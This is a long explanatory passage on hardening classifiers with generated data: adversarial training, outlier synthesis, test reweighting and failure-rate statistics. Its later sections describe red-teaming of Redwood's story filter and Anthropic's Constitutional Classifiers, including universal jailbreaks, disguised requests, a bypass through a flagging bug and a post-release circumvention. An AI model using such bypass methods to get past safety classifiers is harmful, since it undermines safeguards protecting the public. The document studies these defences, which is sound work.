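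### Learning from the generator's features

A diffusion model's images are only part of what it has learned. To predict noise, the network also computes internal features, and Huang and colleagues used these as a second training signal. While the classifier learns to label an attacked image, a small extra network translates its features into the diffusion model's format. The training loss becomes

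$$L_{\text{adversarial}}-\lambda\,\cos\big(g(h(x+\delta)),\,h_{\text{diffusion}}(x)\big)$$

where h gives the classifier's features and g is the small translating network. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of features point the same way, so the classifier gains by making its features for the attacked image match the diffusion model's features for the original, which it computes after adding a little noise. After training, the developer discards both g and the diffusion model.

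The ImageNet results show the effect of this signal separately from that of generated images. All four versions are ConvNeXt-B networks that started from the same pretrained weights. Training used attacks with an L∞ limit of 4/255, and the last column shows results for a kind of attack not used in training.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | L∞ 4/255 | L2 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 71.91% | 49.40% | 40.01% |
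| With diffusion features | 74.53% | 51.77% | 44.65% |
| With 4 million generated images | 74.40% | 54.34% | 43.54% |
| With both | 76.30% | 56.42% | 47.64% |

The combined gain is nearly the sum of the two separate gains, which suggests that the features provide information that the images don't. Generated images also helped far more here than in 2021, when Gowal and colleagues gained 0.86 points on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported scores above 56.42% for larger networks trained on around a billion web images.

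On CIFAR-10, the features matter less when there are many generated images. With 50 million generated images, the features raised a transformer's robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% and its ordinary accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13%.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether any network trained on noisy images would work as a guide. They trained one with the same design as the diffusion model's encoder to classify noisy images instead of denoising them. Using its features as the guide lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.62%, while using the diffusion model raised it to 64.09%. The benefit therefore depends on learning to generate images, not just on training on noisy ones. Chen and colleagues similarly found that a diffusion classifier lost its robustness when they retrained it with an ordinary classification loss.

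### The price in accuracy and computation

Papers on robust networks usually report ordinary accuracy, but not how accurate the same network would be if it had not been made robust. *VanillaBench* provides this comparison for 186 models. On average, robust networks were less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

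Generated data has reduced this loss of ordinary accuracy. The 2023 network with 93.25% ordinary accuracy is only about 2 points below the benchmark's estimate for its design. On CIFAR-100, a smaller network from the same paper scored 72.58%, about 8 points below the estimate for its design. But developers can choose other designs, and the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is 99.5% accurate. MeanSparse, at 93.6%, makes about 13 times as many errors on unattacked inputs. That loss of accuracy is worth accepting only if attacks are common or very harmful.

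Attacking every image with ten gradient steps also makes each training step take about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, not counting the compute used to generate the images. Faster methods attack with a single gradient step. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods without any generated data. The fastest trained a small CIFAR-10 network in 30 minutes and reached 48.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ten-step training took almost two hours and reached 50.49%. Single-step training can fail abruptly, though. One method averaged 32% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that at least one run had collapsed.

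### How far the protection extends

The comparison with RDC showed that a network trained against L∞ changes resists L2 changes much less well than one trained against L2 changes, and vice versa, even when both learn from generated images. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points between measures across ten models.

Results are similar for image changes that don't fit a pixel limit. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-50s on photographs overlaid with semi-transparent coloured shapes. The networks learned to cope with new arrangements of shapes, but not with new colours. People were more than 93% accurate even on the hardest set of overlays they were shown.

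The same study compared 36 existing models under corruptions, overlays and changes of style. With ten times as much training data, the attackers' success rate was only about 3 points lower, and some models trained on small, carefully chosen collections beat others trained on far larger ones. The models were mostly trained on real images in the ordinary way, so the result doesn't directly measure the value of generated data. But it suggests that more data alone won't make a classifier resistant to every kind of change.

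### Whether large generated sets flatter the results

In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that the reported gains are inflated because the networks in effect train on near-duplicates of the test images. They found that large generated sets contain images much closer to the test images, as measured by a network's features, than the original training set does. Robustness improved most on the test images with the closest matches. Training on roughly the 1% of generated images most similar to the test set gave about as much robustness as training on all of them.

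The generators never saw the test images, so this isn't leakage in the usual sense. If someone photographed 50 million more cats, cars and ships in the style of CIFAR-10, many of those photographs would also closely match test images, and people would still consider the benefit real. Gowal and colleagues treated closeness to the test set as a sign of a good generator. The 1% result is also hard to interpret, because choosing those images requires the test set. It shows which images help on this test, but not that the full set would fail on a different one.

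The criticism is stronger as a warning about how to interpret the scores. CIFAR-10's test images come from the same source as its training images, so a generator can fill that narrow region densely. A score of 73.71% then measures robustness within the region and is weak evidence of robustness on photographs from another camera or website. A new test set, collected in a slightly different way, would help show whether the gains extend further. If networks trained on generated images kept their lead on it, the gains would not be limited to CIFAR-10's own test images.

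Generated data also makes training methods hard to compare, because a better score may come from a bigger dataset. Pan and Yao ban it from their benchmark for this reason. In Gowal and colleagues' tests, adding 100 million generated images raised a small ResNet-18's score from 50.64% to 58.50%.

### Teaching a classifier to be unsure

Adversarial training gives every altered image the label of its original. It offers no guidance on a letter shown to a digit classifier, which has no correct label. For such inputs, a developer can generate outliers, images outside the known classes, and penalize confidence on them:

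$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. U gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, and the KL divergence is zero when the classifier does the same. With ten classes, if the classifier gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others, the penalty is 1.85 (using natural logarithms).

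One can work out what a perfectly flexible classifier would do under this loss. If r(x) is the density of real inputs at x and q(x) the density of outliers, it would output

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{r(x)\,p_{\text{real}}(y\mid x)+\beta\,q(x)/K}{r(x)+\beta\,q(x)}$$

With ten classes, β = 1 and an input whose real label is certain, the classifier's confidence is 0.91 where real inputs are nine times as common as outliers, and 0.19 where outliers are nine times as common as real inputs. Outliers that look too much like real inputs therefore lower the classifier's confidence on images it should label. Where there are neither real inputs nor outliers, the formula becomes 0/0 and the loss does not constrain the classifier, so the choice of outliers matters a great deal.

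### Where to put the outliers

Outliers could be almost anything, and no generator can cover all the possibilities. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, focused on outliers near the edges of the known data. They trained a GAN and a classifier together. The GAN's usual loss pulls its images towards the real ones, while an added term, the same KL penalty, pushes them away from regions where the classifier is confident, so the images end up just outside the known classes. In a two-dimensional example, training on outliers spread over a wide area left the classifier overconfident close to the data, and training on outliers nearer the data worked better.

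Generating convincing images near a boundary is difficult, so Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) skipped the images in *VOS*, short for virtual outlier synthesis. Their method works on the features in a network's last layers. It fits a normal distribution to each class's features, draws many points and keeps only the least likely ones as outliers. A small added classifier then learns to separate real features from these points using the quantity

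$$\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

Unlike the softmax probabilities, this value depends on the overall level of the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 2.4, and scores of −8, −9 and −10 give −7.6, although both sets have the same softmax probabilities.

VOS takes little compute because it generates no pixels, but this means the network's earlier layers never process an outlier. If those layers give dogs the same features as cats, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, no virtual outlier can separate the two. The method also assumes that each class's features follow a single bell-shaped distribution. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023) dropped this assumption in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, which finds the edge of the data by measuring distances to nearby training examples.

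*Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced Dream-OOD, which generates outlier images. It trains a network whose image features match Stable Diffusion's text representations of the class names, then picks points in sparse regions of that feature space and uses Stable Diffusion to turn them into images. The classifier trains on these images as outliers, and a developer can inspect them to see whether they fall outside the known classes. *BOOD* (2025) instead starts from features near the classifier's decision boundary and pushes them across it before generating the images. An image made this way may still show a known class, in which case training on it as an outlier makes the classifier less confident on valid inputs.

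### Generated outliers or real ones

An alternative is to use real pictures of other things instead of generated ones. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2019) did this with the same kind of penalty and a large, varied collection of images. Real outliers worked better than outliers generated by a GAN. A collection of unrelated photographs varies in ways that the training data of a ten-class GAN does not.

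A developer who trains on real outliers has to remove any images that show a known class, and for X-rays or microscope slides there may be no large collection of suitable outliers. Most real outliers are also far from the boundary, so the classifier may already be unsure about them. Generated outliers can be placed near the boundary, where they are most useful.

Dream-OOD generates its outliers with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on a huge number of web images, so it draws on outside data just as the TinyImageNet experiment did. If Dream-OOD beats a method trained only on CIFAR-100, the advantage may come more from Stable Diffusion's training data than from where Dream-OOD places the outliers. A fair comparison would also give the competing method real images from the same source.

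### Outliers of another kind

The hope behind boundary outliers is that a classifier taught to be unsure just outside the data will stay unsure farther out. Nothing in the loss ensures this. Suppose inputs are single numbers, with class A at 1, class B at −1 and generated outliers at 3 and −3. A small ReLU network could compute the lead of A's score over B's as

$$g(x)=4x-6\max(0,x-1)+6\max(0,-x-1)$$

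| Input | Lead of A over B | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (class A) | 4 | A | 0.98 |
| 3 (generated outlier) | 0 | none | 0.50 |
| 5 (new outlier) | −4 | B | 0.98 |
| 10 (new outlier) | −14 | B | 1.00 |

The network labels both classes correctly and incurs no penalty on the generated outliers, yet it assigns 5 to the class on the far side, with as much confidence as it has for a real example. One more bend at 3 would fix this, but the training objective does not reward it. Adding outliers at 5 would only move the problem further out. The theorem of Hein and colleagues about ReLU networks far from the data holds whatever examples the networks were trained on. Pixel values have a maximum, so a developer could in principle cover the whole range with outliers, but this is not feasible in thousands of dimensions.

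The same problem occurs with images. After Hein and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 network on noise, it became unsure about noise but stayed confident about CIFAR-100 photographs. Outliers from a modern diffusion model look much more like photographs than noise does, so training on them should help more with unfamiliar photographs, but it may help less with noise, scanned text or images from a faulty camera. A developer can check by leaving entire kinds of unfamiliar input out of both training and the choice of threshold, then measuring risk and coverage on them. Low confidence on more images from the same generator would not show that the classifier can handle other kinds of unfamiliar input.

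## Whether classifiers hardened this way fail less often in use

A classifier's failure rate in use is its chance of an error, averaged over the inputs that actually arrive. If p_use(x) is how often input x arrives and e(x) is the chance that the classifier gets it wrong, the rate is

$$R_{\text{use}}=\sum_x p_{\text{use}}(x)\,e(x)$$

A test on generated inputs averages the same errors but weights each input by p_gen(x), the frequency with which the generator produces it. A change to the classifier can therefore lower its error rate in the test while raising it in use.

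### Reweighting a generated test

Suppose a car's classifier meets clear road signs and snow-covered ones, and a tester generates equal numbers of each. The figures are invented.

| Signs | Share on the road | Share of the test | Errors before hardening | Errors after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Snow-covered | 2% | 50% | 10% | 2% |

Hardening cuts the error rate from 5.05% to 1.15% in the test but raises it from 0.298% to 0.334% on the road, because clear signs are 49 times as common there as snowy ones. It lowers the error rate on the road only where snow covers more than about 2.4% of signs.

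A tester who knows both sets of shares can correct for the difference by weighting each result by the ratio of real to generated frequency:

$$R_{\text{use}}=\sum_x p_{\text{gen}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}\,e(x)$$

Each clear sign then counts 1.96 times and each snowy sign 0.04 times, which gives the correct 0.298% before hardening.

The correction becomes unreliable when the generator rarely produces something that is common in use. If only one generated sign in 10,000 has snow on it, each snowy sign counts 200 times. A test of 10,000 signs will contain about one snowy sign, and the estimated failure rate will be about 0.1% if the classifier gets it right and 2.1% if it doesn't. If the generator never produces snow, the ratio has a zero denominator and more testing can't help. Clear signs then contribute 0.098 percentage points to the failure rate, and snowy signs could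 contribute anything from 0 to 2.

Real images don't come sorted into two types, so the tester has to estimate the ratio, perhaps by training another classifier to tell real inputs from generated ones. Weights correct only for how often a type appears. If generated snow hides less of the sign than real snow does, the estimated failure rate will still be too low. Wiles and colleagues' ResNet-50, for example, failed far more often on real flies than on generated ones. Wrong labels add further error.

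### How many trials a low rate needs

Testing on real inputs avoids these problems but takes a lot of labelling. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$r\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a classifier makes no errors in n independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in a million inputs, a tester needs about three million independent, labelled inputs without an error. Ten thousand video frames from one drive past the same few signs aren't independent, so they provide much less evidence than ten thousand images of signs on different roads.

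The rule also assumes that the classifier's behavior doesn't affect which inputs it receives. An attacker looks for inputs that the classifier gets wrong and sends more of them, so hardening the classifier changes p_use as well as e.

### Hardening a story filter against people

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested a hardened classifier on both ordinary text and text meant to fool it. The team, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted a method for settings where even one failure could be catastrophic. As a harmless stand-in for such a setting, they used a language model to continue fan-fiction stories by one sentence and a classifier to reject any sentence in which a character gets hurt.

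They trained the original classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, then replaced some of these with examples that had fooled it:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, most of them while checking the classifier's score as they typed.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the successful attacks, which gave 12,514 more.
3. Contractors produced another 4,904 with a rewriting tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much they lowered it.

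The final filter rejected a sentence if the classifier gave it more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. At this threshold, it also rejected about a quarter of harmless text, but the language model could generate a replacement, and people rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones. The table compares the original classifier with the one trained on all three kinds of attack.

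| | Original | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless text rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find an attack with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find an attack without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Hardening made no measurable difference on ordinary text, but the test could hardly have shown one. Even if the hardened classifier had missed none of the 2,447 injuries, the rule above would only have put its miss rate below 0.12%, and the original's measured rate was already 0.08%. Finding those injuries took 100,033 labelled examples, and Ziegler and colleagues noted that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure such low rates.

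Attacked text has no comparable error rate, because an attack counted only if it fooled the classifier it was written against. On attacks written against other versions, the later classifiers generally missed fewer injuries than the earlier ones. Attacks that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones almost as often, which suggests that hardening left some old weaknesses in place and created few new ones.

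How much doubling the attack time reduces failures in use depends on how persistent and skilled the attackers are. It will lower the success rate of attackers who give up after ten minutes, but won't stop those who keep going until an attack works. The contractors' attacks on the hardened classifier tended to involve borderline or implied injuries, but the researchers used the tool to find attacks with direct injuries.

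### Training filters from written rules

Anthropic has applied a similar idea to its chatbot, Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the chatbot may and may not discuss. A language model wrote prompts and answers for each item on the list. Programs then translated, paraphrased and disguised these texts, and another model invented new attacks. The researchers also added harmless text so that the classifiers would learn not to block it.

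One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as the chatbot writes it, predicts at each step whether the complete answer will be harmful, and can stop the chatbot partway through.

Sharma and colleagues first asked people to break a prototype. They estimate that 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it. They were mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. No submission got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A person whose legitimate question is refused gets no answer, whereas another sentence could be generated when the story filter rejected one.

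The researchers then trained a more practical version aimed only at chemical weapons and tested it on 5,681 generated attacks that used techniques missing from its training data. The classifiers reduced the attackers' success rate from 86% to under 5%. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%. More training data and more ways of altering it both improved detection at a fixed rate of false alarms, so the generated text clearly helped on this test.

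The 86% and 5% rates come from attacks that Sharma and colleagues kept because they worked on a model without safety training, so they don't estimate how often harmful requests succeed in use. On a sample of prompts from the human testers, the chatbot gave harmful answers 14% of the time without classifiers and 0.5% with the prototype. The testers had often softened their questions to get past the classifiers, which also made the answers less harmful. The topics and grading differed between the two tests too, but the gap between the 86% and 14% baselines shows how much these rates depend on which attacks the tester chooses.

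The harm from a given failure rate also depends on whether the failures are independent. If a project needs ten separate answers and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting each one in useful detail, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak the chances aren't independent, because the same method works on nearly every question. Sharma and colleagues therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks.

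Some failures occur even when the classifier correctly flags an answer. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a programming error that let a little more text through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Tests of the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

### Counting attacks on later versions

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one participant found a universal jailbreak in a later bug bounty, which paid people for breaking the classifiers. Further testing showed that some attacks could make a request or an answer look harmless when a classifier read it alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a classifier to judge each answer together with the request, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

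To save computation, the final system checks every conversation with a simple linear classifier, which uses numbers the chatbot has already computed while writing its answer. Only suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of the total, go to a larger classifier. In the table, a serious bypass is an attack that got at least half the detail of an unrestricted answer on more than five of eight test questions. The table gives computation relative to the previous generation of classifiers.

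| System | Computation | Real traffic refused | Serious bypasses | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The fall in computation is large and easy to measure, but the improvement in security is less certain because there were so few bypasses. The final system had about a quarter as many bypasses per query as the previous generation. If the two were equally secure, a split at least this favourable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time. The three newer systems combined had 8 bypasses in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

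Even that calculation wrongly treats the queries as independent trials by equally skilled attackers. The payment rules, some of the questions and the chatbot being protected also changed between rounds. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A low count may therefore reflect who took part as well as how secure the system is.

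A successful attack may also make the chatbot less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised a test of difficult science questions in two ways, the chatbot's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. This difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### What real traffic can measure

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a classifier processes live inputs but its decisions don't affect users. It flagged 0.05% of queries, so false refusals could have made up at most 0.05% of queries that month.

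The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, a drop of almost nine-tenths. But its own figure for the previous generation is 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Averages over all traffic don't show differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false refusals was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

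A flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests the classifier missed. Suppose that 100 of ten million requests are harmful, and that the classifier flags 5,000 requests, including 95 of the harmful ones. About 98% of the flags would be false alarms, and the five missed requests would be among the 9,995,000 that weren't flagged. A reviewer who read 100,000 of those at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding even one.

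### What happened after release

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got around the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released to the public on June 9, 2026. The classifiers were meant to block dangerous help with cyberattacks, but the researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government restricted foreign access to the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

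Anthropic considers the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and in its view the bypass only reached requests within this safety margin. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't predict how well the classifier will block new ones. A failure rate can't be calculated from this episode either, because nobody has published how many people tried to bypass the classifiers or how many succeeded without reporting it.

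The safety margin makes false refusals harder to count. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups by risk. It expects to allow many requests in the second-lowest group, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, but blocks a large fraction of them as a precaution. A programmer would call such a refusal an error, but Anthropic intended it. Bypasses also vary in severity, and a simple count gives a trivial one the same weight as a disastrous one. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale based on how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, and how easy it is to find and use.

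The number of false refusals can change a lot after a model's release. Fable 5, for example, launched with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, updated the training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this reduced the number of biology questions sent to the other model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no before-and-after miss rate, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a less strict one.

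Later releases have the same trade-off. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to block a request than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. The company had found no evidence of a bypass at the highest level of its severity scale. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that on November 30, 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

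### Medical images from other places

For medical classifiers, the closest evidence comes from existing collections of real images gathered in places the labelled training data didn't cover. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues trained diffusion models on medical images and added the generated images to the classifiers' training data. They generated equal numbers of images for groups such as men and women, or different hospitals, while keeping each disease as common as before.

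They tested the method on three kinds of image:

- On microscope slides from a hospital not used in training (the Camelyon collection), generated images combined with random colour changes raised accuracy by 48.5% relative to a classifier trained with neither. But the combination was only 3.2% better than colour changes alone, which must therefore have provided a gain of about 44% by themselves.
- On chest X-rays from another institution, generated images raised the average AUROC for five conditions by 5.2% in relative terms. They also reduced the gap between men and women by 44.6%. The diffusion model had seen no images from that institution.
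- On skin images from Australia, the classifier's sensitivity to three high-risk cancers, meaning the share of cases it caught, rose by 63.5% in relative terms. Ktena and colleagues got this result after cutting the training data to at most 100 images from the less common sex, to see how the method coped with a severe imbalance.

The diffusion model for the skin images had also trained on unlabelled pictures from the Australian collection. A developer could do the same if a new clinic supplied pictures in advance. But the result doesn't show how well the classifier would work in a clinic from which the developer had no images.

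None of these figures is a failure rate in use, partly because test collections contain different proportions of disease than clinics do. Half the image patches in the Camelyon test contain tumour tissue. If classifier A is right on 90% of both tumour and healthy patches, and classifier B on 98% of tumour patches and 86% of healthy ones, B scores higher on this test, 92% to 90%. But where only 1% of patches contain a tumour, A is right 90% of the time and B 86%. A pathologist might still prefer B because missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm, but the test score alone isn't enough to choose between them. Ktena and colleagues also warn that results on small patches have limited clinical meaning and that researchers should test whole slides.

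Newer studies of chest X-rays also report benefits on benchmarks. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (2026) measured the difference in AUROC between demographic groups. For one classifier trained on generated images, the gap between racial groups was 0.014, compared with 0.030 to 0.075 for classifiers trained on real images. Its gap between age groups was 0.017, within the range of 0.011 to 0.036 for the others. A gap can also narrow because a classifier does worse on the group it used to handle best, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors.

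### The missing field comparisons

No published clinical trial appears to have compared a medical classifier trained with generated images to the same classifier trained without them. No public road data appears to separate the effect of generated training images from the effect of other changes to a car's software. The Constitutional Classifiers have run on real user traffic, but Anthropic hasn't published a comparison with similar classifiers trained only on real conversations.

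Comparing a hardened classifier with an ordinary one can take fewer expert labels than measuring each failure rate separately. A hospital could run both on the same incoming scans, without using their answers in care, and have experts label only the scans on which they disagree. Where the classifiers agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those scans don't affect the difference between their failure rates. Suppose they disagree about whether disease is present on 400 of 100,000 scans, and experts side with the hardened classifier on 250 and the ordinary one on 150. The hardened classifier then made 100 fewer errors, so its failure rate was 0.1 percentage points lower. To estimate how often both classifiers fail together, the experts would also need to label a random sample of the remaining scans.

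The method works less well for misuse, because attackers have no reason to change their requests to get around a classifier that isn't blocking anything. A developer could instead assign users at random to one of two live classifiers, but would still have to find the harmful requests that each classifier let through.
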